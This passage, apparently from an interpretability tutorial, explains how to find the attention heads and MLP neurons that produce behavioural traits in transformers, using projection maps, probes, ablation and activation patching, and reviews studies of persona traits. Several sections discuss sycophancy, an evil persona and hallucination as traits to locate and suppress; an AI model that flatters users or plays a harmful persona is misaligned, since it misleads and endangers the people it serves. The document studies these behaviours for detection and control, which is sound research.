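# Finding which attention heads and MLP neurons compute a behavioural trait in a transformer

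## Traits, directions and the parts of a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Chatbots run on these models, and their replies show tendencies that persist across topics, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, keeping up a cheerful tone, or playing a character who wants to harm people. Here, a trait means a tendency like these that runs through a whole response. Researchers can often detect a trait from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while making a prediction, because the activations shift in roughly the same direction whenever the trait is present.

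Researchers can monitor a trait's direction, or add it to the activations to bring the trait out, which is called steering. But the direction does not show which attention heads or MLP neurons produced the shift. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP neurons process the information at a single token. An eight-billion-parameter model has around a thousand heads and several hundred thousand neurons. Researchers narrow them down by measuring what each head adds to the trait direction, by swapping activations between runs, by attribution patching with a probe score as the metric, and by ablating the neurons aligned with a trait vector. All of these methods rely on the way a transformer adds up the outputs of its parts.

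### The residual stream as a sum

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a typical model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before any layer runs. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Each part computes an output from the current vector and adds it back in. Researchers speak of components "reading from" and "writing to" the stream, which is shorthand for a matrix multiplication on the way in and another on the way out.

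An attention head does its work in three steps. It multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by a matrix to get a shorter "value" vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the tokens involved. Last, it multiplies this average by an output matrix, which brings it back to full width. In ordinary code that last step looks like a joint operation, since the program stacks the averages r_1, r_2 and so on from all the heads in a layer and multiplies the whole stack by one large matrix, W_O. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut W_O into slices, one for each head, and that the product is then a plain sum:

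attention output = r_1 W_O[1] + r_2 W_O[2] + … + r_H W_O[H]

So each head has its own full-width output. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used the same split in *Steering at the Source* to isolate single heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, groups of heads share some of their input matrices, but each head has its own slice of W_O, so the attention output is still the sum of the head outputs.

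The MLP divides even more finely, into neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and passes the result through a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call this vector the neuron's value weight. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) uses the better term "output vector", because "value" already has a meaning in attention. The output vector of neuron j is column j of the MLP's second matrix, W_down. Many current models use a gated MLP, which also multiplies the activation by the stream's dot product with a second set of input weights, but the resulting number still scales one fixed vector. A neuron can therefore write only multiples of its output vector, whereas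 a head can write a different vector at each token, within the 64 or 128 dimensions that its slice of W_O typically spans.

Putting the pieces together, and leaving out constant bias terms, the residual stream h at a given position and layer is

h = embedding + Σ (r_i W_O[i], over all heads so far) + Σ (a_j v_j, over all neurons so far)

where a_j is the activation of neuron j and v_j its output vector. The equation is exact. It is also easy to over-read, because the terms depend on one another. An early head changes the vector that later neurons and heads take as input, and they respond to it non-linearly. Doubling the head's output doubles that head's own term and may do almost anything to the terms that come after. Each part of a layer also rescales the stream before reading it (layer normalisation), a step that Elhage and colleagues set aside for simplicity.

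What a component writes does not always last. Elhage and colleagues say that it persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints of deletion in some neurons whose output weights point almost directly against their input weights, so that the neurons may cancel what they read. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes any signal written at one layer as preserved and passed on to all later layers, without this condition.

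### Making a trait vector

A trait vector is usually a difference in means, the average of activations with the trait minus the average of activations without it. These activations come from contrast pairs, which are pairs of matched prompts where one prompt brings out the trait and the other does not.

The standard recipe for traits of character comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), who call the result a persona vector. They wrote five pairs of system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), with one prompt in each pair to induce the trait and one to suppress it, and 20 questions that give the trait a chance to show. Asking every question under every prompt yields 200 responses. For each response one averages the residual stream over the response tokens at a chosen layer, and the trait vector is then

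v = mean of h over the trait responses − mean of h over the other responses

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, use a larger version, with 40 questions and 400 responses per trait. For empathy, one system prompt asks for deep understanding and compassion, and the other asks for detachment and a focus on facts alone. A typical question is about a close friend who has just lost a job. The model does not always follow the prompt, so a second model grades each response from 0 to 100 for empathy. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the empathetic prompt that scored above 50 and responses to the detached prompt that scored below 50. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also discard incoherent responses.

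Because the questions are the same on both sides, the subtraction largely cancels their topics, but any other average difference between the two sets remains. For example, compassionate replies may well be longer than detached ones or use warmer words, and the vector will then partly reflect those differences. Because the vector is averaged over the response, it also reflects the text the model has already written while expressing the trait, as well as the effects of the system prompt. A head that only detects the tone of the previous sentence can therefore contribute to the vector.

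There is also no single correct vector for a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the field has no precise definition of a persona, so they use a working definition, which is a description in words plus a grading rubric. Several ways of eliciting the same persona all gave them vectors that steered the model, but each brought out somewhat different facets of the persona. They also extracted vectors at successive stages of the training of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The earliest vectors they could extract had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), yet they could already steer the finished chat model. Directions that far apart may come from different components, so a list of "the heads behind sycophancy" is a list for one particular vector, taken at one layer.

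### Probes and probe scores

The main alternative to subtracting means is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether the trait is present. The probe is usually a logistic regression. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that training fits the probe's weight vector to separate all the individual examples, while the difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups.

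Either kind of vector turns an activation into a number by a dot product. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call this number the probe score:

probe score = w · h

where w is the trait vector or the probe's weights. Since h is a sum, the score is a sum too. Each head adds w · (r_i W_O[i]) and each neuron adds a_j (w · v_j), which is what makes it possible to keep accounts component by component. Only components at or before the layer where one reads h appear in those accounts.

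The choice of w can affect which heads appear responsible for a trait. Suppose a trait shifts two coordinates of the activations equally, so that the difference in means is (1, 1), but for unrelated reasons the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second only 0.25. Under standard assumptions, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate's shift by its variance, which gives (0.25, 4) and weights the second coordinate sixteen times as heavily as the first. This weighting is sensible for detecting the trait but misleading for finding its source, because a head responsible for the whole shift in the first coordinate would barely change the probe score.

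*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a trained probe a "filter", the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a difference in means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models, using a series of directions running from a variance-adjusted probe to the plain difference in means. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, against 60 to 89% for the difference in means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at an equal disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely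 to a mismatch between the texts they used for probing and those they used for steering.

Other work supports this. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) shows how logistic regression can tilt away from a feature's true direction to reduce interference from a second, partly overlapping feature. It also reports that directions built from means classify about as well and have more causal influence on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes "dead weight", a direction on which a probe relies heavily although changing it has almost no effect on the network's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) seems to use the right default. It traced the components that feed a concept direction with the difference in means as the target, and used the variance-corrected version only to measure accuracy.

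The choice between the two kinds of direction will hardly matter for some traits. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and found cosine similarities of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty the similarities were 0.94 and 0.80, and the lowest came from the case where honest and dishonest examples overlapped most. The choice needs the most care when a trait is hard to separate.

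### Four meanings of "computes the trait"

A high probe score at a layer shows that the trait can be decoded from that layer's activations, but not that the layer computes the trait. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example. Even if a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse a request, the layer may not compute refusal, since earlier layers could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

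Even with experiments in place of correlations, "which component computes the trait?" can mean four different things:

- Which component writes the direction, in the sense that its own output has a large dot product with w?
- Which component supplies the input that makes the writing happen?
- Which component is necessary, so that the trait disappears without it?
- Which component is sufficient, so that it can produce the trait when the others are not contributing?

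*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example that shows the difference between writing a direction and supplying the information needed to write it. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by writing the direction that makes "Prize" likely. The head writes nothing along that direction, but without it the neuron would not have the combination to respond to. A trait could easily work the same way, with a head that copies a cue from the system prompt and a neuron, many layers later, that converts the cue into the trait direction. Whether one credits the head or the neuron depends on whether one asked which component supplies the information or which writes the direction.

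*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. If a trait appears only when components A and B are both active, as in an AND gate, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either one is enough, as in an OR gate, each is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who removes the components of an OR gate one at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that both are irrelevant.

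A component can also be necessary for a trait simply because it is necessary for many other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. For circuits made up of whole components, removing one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made up of individual MLP neurons were specific to their task, but less consistent from one input to another. If removing a head eliminates sycophancy, it is therefore worth checking what else the removal affected.

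### Direct and total effects

The distinction between writing and supplying corresponds to the distinction between direct and total effects. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the metric, with all later components held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the metric when the component is altered and later components can respond. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure both for a head's effect on the model's final output. To measure the direct effect, one runs the model normally and replaces the head's output only at the very end, when no later component can react. To measure the total effect, one replaces the output at the head itself and lets all later components recompute.

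When the metric is a probe score, the direct effect is the dot product of w with the change in the component's output. The calculation is less simple for final outputs, because the model rescales the residual stream before turning it into predictions. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) froze the scale at its value from the normal run so that each layer's contribution stayed additive.

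In a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of altering a component was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since altering a component removes its own contribution and also disrupts whatever depends on it. But later components changed their own outputs in ways that offset the alteration, which is known as self-repair. For the single kind of head that *Successor Heads* studied, most of the effect was direct, and the findings held whichever way the effect was measured. The gap between direct and total effects varies in size, so one has to measure it in each case.

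Papers differ in what they call the "total effect". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) follows the older convention of causal mediation analysis, which measures the effect of changing the prompt. There, "total effect" means the whole change in the output from one prompt to another, and "natural indirect effect" means the part that passes through a given component. In the natural indirect effect, the component takes its value from the other prompt while everything downstream responds freely. McGrath and colleagues use "total effect" for this second quantity, as does the definition above.

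### A toy model

A very small transformer illustrates these distinctions and will serve as a test case for each method. Its residual stream has two coordinates. The first, x1, is a cue, some feature of the prompt that calls for the trait. The second, x2, is the trait, so w = (0, 1) and the probe score is x2. There is one contrast pair, made up of a trait prompt and a neutral prompt, and the embedding contributes zero to both coordinates for both prompts.

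Two attention heads, A and B, write first. On the trait prompt, head A writes (2, 0) and head B writes (0, 0.5). On the neutral prompt, both write zero. A single MLP neuron, N, then reads x1. Its activation is g = max(0, x1 − 1), which is zero until x1 exceeds 1 and then increases by the same amount as x1. Its output vector is (0, 3), so it writes (0, 3g).

| | Trait prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
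| Head A writes | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Head B writes | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Residual stream when N reads it | (2, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Activation g of neuron N | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron N writes | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Final residual stream | (2, 3.5) | (0, 0) |
| Probe score | 3.5 | 0 |

The toy example leaves out layer normalisation. It has only one token position, so the heads' outputs are given, and it assumes the trait direction is known. A researcher who had only this contrast pair and subtracted one final residual stream from the other would get (2, 3.5), which includes a large component from the cue.

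## Measuring what each head adds to the trait direction

The probe score is a sum over components, so the most direct way to find the heads behind a trait is to compute each head's term. The per-head projection map is a table of these terms, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Building it requires recording each head's output as the model runs, but no gradients or changes to the model.

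### Splitting the score

Let m_l stand for the whole output of the MLP in layer l. Leaving out constant bias terms as before, the probe score is

w · h = w · embedding + Σ w · (r_i W_O[i]) + Σ w · m_l

where the first sum runs over heads and the second over MLP layers. The terms should add up to the score one gets from h directly, which is a good test of the code.

The term w · (r_i W_O[i]) equals r_i · (W_O[i] w), so one can compute it without building the head's full-width output. The vector W_O[i] w is fixed and has 64 or 128 numbers, so one computes it only once per head. The map then requires one run of the model per response and one short dot product per head and token.

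A map made from a single prompt mixes the trait with everything else in the prompt. Some heads write much the same vector whatever the text, and if that vector happens to point along w, the head gets a high score that has nothing to do with the trait. The remedy is to average over the response tokens and over many prompts, and then subtract the neutral condition:

entry for head i = w · [(mean r_i over trait responses − mean r_i over neutral responses) W_O[i]]

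Constant biases cancel in the subtraction, but the embedding term generally does not, because the model writes different words in the two conditions. For example, an enthusiastic reply may contain more exclamation marks, whose embeddings may already point partly along w. A large embedding entry therefore suggests that the trait vector partly reflects vocabulary.

If w is the difference in means from the same responses, the entries add up to w · w, the squared length of w. Dividing each entry by this total gives shares that sum to 1. Some shares may be negative, since a component can write against the trait direction, and others may then exceed 1.

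### Normalisation and shared matrices

Layer normalisation affects the split only when w comes from normalised activations, such as the input to an attention layer, rather than from the raw residual stream. Normalisation divides the stream by a scale s that depends on all of h, so each term in the sum depends on the others. Freezing s at its value from the normal run, as McGrath and colleagues did for final outputs, divides every term by the same fixed number and makes the split exact again. Some models also subtract the average coordinate or multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, but these steps are linear, so one can apply them to each term separately.

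If the scale s is frozen, a head's entry omits the head's effect on s. A head that writes a large vector in an unrelated direction increases s, which shrinks every other component's contribution. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report that the scale varies little between examples in trained models. But their experiments compared almost identical sentences, and the scale may well differ more between a manic reply and a flat one.

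Some models, including gemma-3-12b, normalise the attention output a second time before adding it to the stream. Head i then adds its usual output, divided by the scale of the layer's whole attention output and multiplied by that layer's learned factors. One has to freeze this second scale too. Otherwise the entries don't add up to the probe score, and heads in layers with large raw outputs appear more important than they are.

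The measurement needs no correction for grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share key and value matrices, because each head still has its own slice of W_O. But heads in the same group average the same value vectors, so high scores for two of them may reflect the same information.

### The toy map and its variants

In the toy model, the entries are 0 for head A, 0.5 for head B and 3 for neuron N, which add up to the probe score of 3.5. Neuron N accounts for 86% of the score and head B for 14%. Head A's entry is 0 even though N would not have activated without it, because the map measures only direct effects.

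Researchers use several versions of this calculation, and they can rank the same components differently:

| Measure | Head A | Head B | Neuron N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with w = (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity with w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product with the difference in means, (2, 3.5) | 4 | 1.75 | 10.5 |
| Dot product with the attention output, (2, 0.5) | 4 | 0.25 | no entry |

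Cosine similarity ignores how much a component writes. It helps catch heads that score highly only because their output is very large and slightly tilted towards w. But it ranks head B and neuron N equally, even though N writes six times as much, and it could rank a head that writes almost nothing at the top.

The difference in means in the third row includes the cue as well as the trait, so head A now gets about a quarter of the total. Head A does matter, but it would get the same score of 4 against this vector even if N did not respond to the cue at all. Head A gets this score because its output leaked into the trait vector, whether or not any later component used that output.

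The last row follows Izawa and colleagues, who take each layer's average attention output with the trait minus its average without it, then compute the dot product of each head's contribution in that layer with this difference. If heads A and B are in the same layer, head A now ranks above head B, the reverse of their order in the first row. This method shows which heads account for the change in a layer's attention output, whatever that change consists of. It leaves out MLPs. Some head will also rank highest in every layer, so one needs separate evidence that the layer matters for the trait.

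For HeadScore, described in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a probe on the outputs of individual heads instead of on the residual stream. The probe classified the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as a person and their mother, or a bridge and the river it crosses. Each input to the probe was one coordinate of one head's full-width output. An eight-billion-parameter model has about four million of these coordinates, so they kept the 3,000 for each relation that best separated the training examples.

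A head's HeadScore is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Each coordinate's weight is the probe's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of the probe's weights for the other relations. With only two classes, trait and neutral, it would be the trait weight minus the neutral weight.

The basic map measures every head against the same w, so a head can score only by writing along that direction. HeadScore gives each head its own set of weights, so a head can score by writing anything informative in any direction, including one that no later layer reads. Popovič and Färber warn that their scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation. HeadScore is therefore closer to a map of probe accuracy per head, which shows where a trait is readable, than to a map of what builds the trait direction.

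The quality of the scores also depends on having enough examples. With five examples of each of five relations, probes on the separate head outputs reached 90 to 91% accuracy in four Llama and Qwen models, compared with 75 to 87% for probes on the undivided attention activations. With one example of each relation, the probes on separate head outputs reached only 38 to 43%, compared with 59 to 66% for the probes on undivided activations. When a probe has thousands of inputs and only a handful of examples, many different sets of weights can fit those examples, and the HeadScores would change with the weights.

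Popovič and Färber also split each head's contribution by source token. This works for any of these maps because r_i is a weighted average over positions, so a head's entry is a sum with one term per position. They used the split to test whether their probe relied on telltale words, and found that only 5 to 8% of its errors clearly fitted that explanation. For a trait, the split could distinguish a head that draws on the system prompt from one that draws on the cheerful words the model has already written, which a map averaged over response tokens cannot do.

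### Three heads for six personas

Izawa and colleagues used head scores to look for the source of six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three relate to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three to personality (humorous, passionate and "loser", which expects to fail at everything). The team wanted to steer these traits without making the text incoherent. In one test, they asked a humorous Qwen how to recycle household items and steered it further towards humour through the residual stream. As they increased the steering strength, its coherency fell from 78 out of 100 to 0.3. They suspected that the stream carries too much unrelated information at any one layer, and that steering where the trait first appears would be cleaner.

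GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses for trait and coherency. Three human judges agreed with its ordering of paired responses 93% of the time on the trait and 92% on coherency. These pairs were easy to order, since one response in each had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

**Finding the layer.** Izawa and colleagues extracted a separate trait vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP layer and compared their directions. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, shifted sharply at one attention layer, and then stayed stable to the end. For all six personas, this shift was at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama. To check whether the shift was a general feature of the models, they repeated the comparison with average activations from 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no sharp change at the same layer, and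 Qwen showed a weaker version of the pattern.

Before the shift, the trait vectors of neighbouring attention and MLP outputs pointed in opposite directions. On a full projection map, the next MLP's entries could therefore largely cancel those of the heads. Someone who looked only at the heads might credit early heads with a contribution that does not persist to the layer where the trait is measured. This is a good reason to include the MLP entries even when the question is about heads.

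They then added 2.5 times each layer's own trait vector to that layer's output, with a system prompt instructing the model to behave neutrally. Steering the attention layers at the shift substantially amplified the traits, except that hallucination in Qwen responded most to steering at layer 19. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect. The test favours layers with large trait vectors, because each layer's push was proportional to the size of its vector.

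Within the chosen layer, the same few heads scored highest for every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Ranking by cosine similarity picked out the same heads with less contrast, so their high scores are not simply due to large outputs. The head numbering is inconsistent. Qwen has 28 heads per layer and Llama has 32, so heads 28 and 32 exist only if counting starts from one, but a longer list for Llama also includes a head 0. Anyone reusing these heads should therefore recompute the map.

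There are at least two possible explanations for why the same heads score highly for six such different personas. The heads may control style in general, as their name suggests. They could also carry whatever role the system prompt assigns, because every trait prompt began by describing the model as a certain kind of assistant, such as "evil" or "humorous", while every neutral prompt began by describing it as a helpful assistant. Contrast pairs that bring out a trait without naming a role would help distinguish these explanations.

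Steering any one of the identified heads with 7.5 times its natural trait vector raised trait scores, though the most effective head varied by persona. Heads with higher contribution scores tended to have larger steering effects, but this relationship is partly built in. A head's contribution score measures how far its trait vector extends along the layer's output, and the experiment pushed each head by a multiple of that same vector, so a head with twice the score was pushed twice as far in that direction. A fairer comparison would push every head by the same amount.

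**Removing the heads.** Ablation is a better test of whether the model normally relies on these heads. Izawa and colleagues used system prompts that asked for the trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero at every prompt and response token. In Qwen, they removed heads cumulatively from layers 20, 15 and 19, in that order. Trait scores fell sharply, but removing random heads caused no such fall. Coherency and general knowledge held steady, and so did instruction-following when they removed the heads in layer 20. Llama showed a similar pattern, but they ran the random-head control only in Qwen.

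The fall in trait scores after ablation is good evidence that the high-scoring heads as a group contribute to the traits. It is weaker evidence for the paper's main claim that only three heads govern them, because the ablated set grew to include heads from three layers. Izawa and colleagues chose those layers because steering them had amplified the traits, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect is confined to a single layer. Later components can compensate for part of an ablation, so the fall in scores does not directly measure how much the heads normally contribute.

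The same experiment also shows why a high score within a layer is not enough to establish that a head matters for a trait. High-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 of Qwen matched their layers' outputs, but removing them had a negligible effect on the traits. These heads contributed heavily to their layers' outputs, but those outputs did not matter much for the behaviour.

**Steering with the heads.** Izawa and colleagues then compared five places to steer: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the whole attention output, the high-scoring heads alone, and those heads plus heads with strongly negative scores. For hallucination in Qwen, they used three heads in layer 19. They tried a range of strengths at each place and averaged the best trait result available at each level of coherency from 80 upwards. The tests covered 12 conditions per model, some adding the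 trait under neutral prompts and the others suppressing it under trait prompts.

The high-scoring heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For adding humour to Qwen, they scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the better of the two residual-stream sites. Including the negative heads lowered the score to 41.1. Llama's three exceptions all involved adding a safety-related trait, and the residual stream after attention did best in each. For hallucination, that site scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

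The heads had the clearest advantage in suppression, where they outscored the other sites in every condition on a more pessimistic version of the score. For hallucination in Llama, they reached 89.2, while neither the residual stream nor the whole attention output exceeded 47.2. Adding an evil persona was much harder, and no site averaged more than 6.1 in either model on the same version of the score. These heads are therefore not enough to produce coherent evil responses under a neutral prompt.

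These comparisons show that the heads are a good place to intervene, but not that they normally produce the trait. Subtracting a head's trait vector once (a strength of 1) removes its average contribution. Izawa and colleagues tried strengths up to 14, which would make the head write strongly against the trait. This could suppress the trait very effectively even if the head normally supplied only a small part of it.

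The results were less clear-cut in two larger models. In gemma-3-12b, steering the attention output amplified traits at six layers between 18 and 28, and no single shift in direction stood out across traits. Heads 7 and 8 had high scores in layer 24, but steering head 2 also raised the trait substantially. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its MLP networks), steering was effective at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait. Some of this model's heads scored highly across all traits, but the scores only partly predicted which heads worked for steering.

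Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread the same function over more layers. But the two larger models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The finding of one layer and three heads comes from two models of similar size, which is too little evidence to expect the same result in other models.

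### Checking a direction found by intervention

A projection map can also test claims that come from interventions. Makelov and colleagues used a very small network to show that a search inside an MLP can find a direction that changes the model's behaviour when altered, even though the MLP doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour.

The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The first value tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third contributes.

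If we replace the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) in a run with x = 1 with the component from a run with x = 3, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network would give the same output for x = 3, even though the swap didn't change the third value, which normally carries the information. The first value differs between the two runs, and the swap carried that difference into the second value, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

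They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit in which four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use the signal to pick the other name. Those researchers had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

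Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used optimisation to find a direction in that MLP's hidden activations that seemed to carry the position signal. Swapping the component along this direction between sentences reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, whereas swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. Much of the direction lay in the part of the activation space that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and removing that part of the direction cut the effect from 47% to 13.5%.

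Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the MLP carries the signal in two parts that normally cancel, though they cannot completely rule it out. When they ran the search on an MLP with random weights placed at the same point, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. An MLP that has learned nothing can hardly contain a meaningful pair of cancelling signals, so finding such a direction is poor evidence about what the real MLP does.

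A projection map provides the missing check. A separate search in the residual stream after layer 8 had found a direction for the position signal, and the MLP swap wrote along almost the same direction. Makelov and colleagues ran the model on ordinary sentences, without the swap, and computed the dot product of each head's and each MLP's output with the direction from the search. Only the heads that signal position had dot products that differed between the two name orders. The layer-8 MLP wrote strongly along this direction only during the swap.

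The same check would work for traits. If a researcher finds a direction inside an MLP that makes a model sycophantic, they can take the direction it writes into the residual stream and compute the MLP's entry on ordinary contrast pairs. An entry near zero suggests that the intervention works through a pathway the model does not normally use. Difference-in-means vectors like those of Izawa and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they are computed from activations that vary with the trait. Steering a head at 7.5 times its natural vector may still produce effects that its normal output does not.

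A near-zero entry does not mean that a component is unimportant overall, though. Head A in the toy model also has an entry of zero, yet the trait largely depends on it. Finding such a head requires changing its output and recomputing the later layers.

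## Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. The later layers then recompute, so patching measures the component's total effect and can find parts like head A in the toy model.

The method can also rule out heads that only look important. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head in layer 26 whose attention shifted more than any other head's when the prompt set up a sycophantic persona. Removing that head barely changed the model's outputs, and the paper concludes that the head was reacting to a persona already present in the residual stream.

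### One swap, step by step

A basic experiment takes a contrast pair and goes as follows:

1. Run the model on one prompt (the source) and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the other prompt (the destination), but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value.
3. Let every later component recompute, and record a metric such as the probe score.
4. Compare the result with an ordinary run on the destination prompt.

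One then repeats steps 2 to 4 for each component. Testing every head in a model with 1,024 heads takes 1,024 patched runs per contrast pair, and many more if one tests token positions separately.

For an attention head, the convenient activation to swap is r_i, the weighted average of value vectors before multiplication by W_O[i]. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches at this point because each head has its own r_i even under grouped-query attention, where a swap in the shared key or value matrices could affect several heads at once.

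The prompts determine what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark. Copying them from a run on the Italian version of the sentence finds the components that track the language, and may miss the ones that retrieve the Colosseum's location. Trait prompts and neutral prompts usually differ in wording and length as well as in the trait, so a swap can pick out heads that respond to any of these differences.

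The prompts also have to line up, since a swap at the twelfth token makes little sense if that token plays a different role in each prompt. One way around this is to swap only at the last token, but this misses anything that happens at earlier tokens.

The in-context learning study uses two controls that would also work for traits. The first takes the saved activations from a prompt with the same rule but different words, so any remaining effect can't depend on the specific words. For sycophancy, the saved activations could come from a sycophantic conversation about another topic. The second control swaps the same number of randomly chosen heads.

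### Which way to swap

Copying neutral activations into the trait run tests whether a component is necessary. If the trait weakens, it depended on the component's original activations. Copying trait activations into the neutral run tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the trait. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test noising and the second denoising.

In the toy model, the trait run has a probe score of 3.5 and the neutral run a score of 0. Swapping each component gives:

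| Component swapped | Score of trait run with neutral value | Fall | Score of neutral run with trait value | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Head B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron N | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The drops in score add up to 6.5, although the whole score is only 3.5, because head A and neuron N lie on the same path. A supplies the cue and N converts it into the trait direction, so interrupting either one removes the same 3 points, and the sum counts them twice. Patching effects therefore can't be added up as shares of the trait, as the entries of a projection map can. Measuring a group's contribution requires swapping the whole group at once. Swapping A and N together lowers the score by only 3.

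Both directions give the same numbers here because a single head supplies the cue. Suppose instead that two heads each write (1, 0), and N activates only when x1 exceeds 1, which requires both heads. Putting either head's neutral value into the trait run lowers the score by 3, but putting either head's trait value into the neutral run doesn't change it. A researcher who ran only the second kind of swap, which tests sufficiency, would find N and miss both heads.

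Suppose instead that each head writes (2, 0) and N's activation cannot rise above 1. Either head alone is then enough. Swapping its trait value into the neutral run raises the score by 3, but swapping its neutral value into the trait run leaves the score unchanged, because the other head still supplies the cue. This time, a test of necessity would miss both heads.

Late components have an advantage in tests of sufficiency. N's activation from the trait run already reflects the cue from head A, so copying it into the neutral run also copies A's contribution. A late component that restores a trait on its own may therefore depend on many earlier ones.

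*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing a "plain" run of each example with a "deceptive" run in which the model gives the sycophantic answer. It ranks what it calls opinion heads by their individual effects, then tests them in groups by copying their outputs from the plain run into the deceptive run at the last token, adding one head at a time. Swapping the top four heads reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%, and adding more heads made little further difference.

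All the examples were already sycophantic, so the sycophancy rate could only fall, and some of the drop could come from disturbing the model. But switching off individual opinion heads raised accuracy in the deceptive runs by up to 44%, while reducing accuracy in the plain runs by at most 6%. This suggests that the heads matter more for following the user's opinion than for answering questions in general.

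### Following one route

An ordinary swap affects everything downstream. Path patching sends the swapped output to one chosen receiver, while everything else continues to receive the original. In the toy model, we can give N the neutral output of head A but leave A's trait output in the final residual stream. N then stays inactive and the score falls by 3. If we instead swap A's output in the final stream but not in N's input, the score stays the same. All of A's effect on the score therefore passes through N.

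When the metric is a probe score, patching only the direct route from each component to the score reproduces the projection map.

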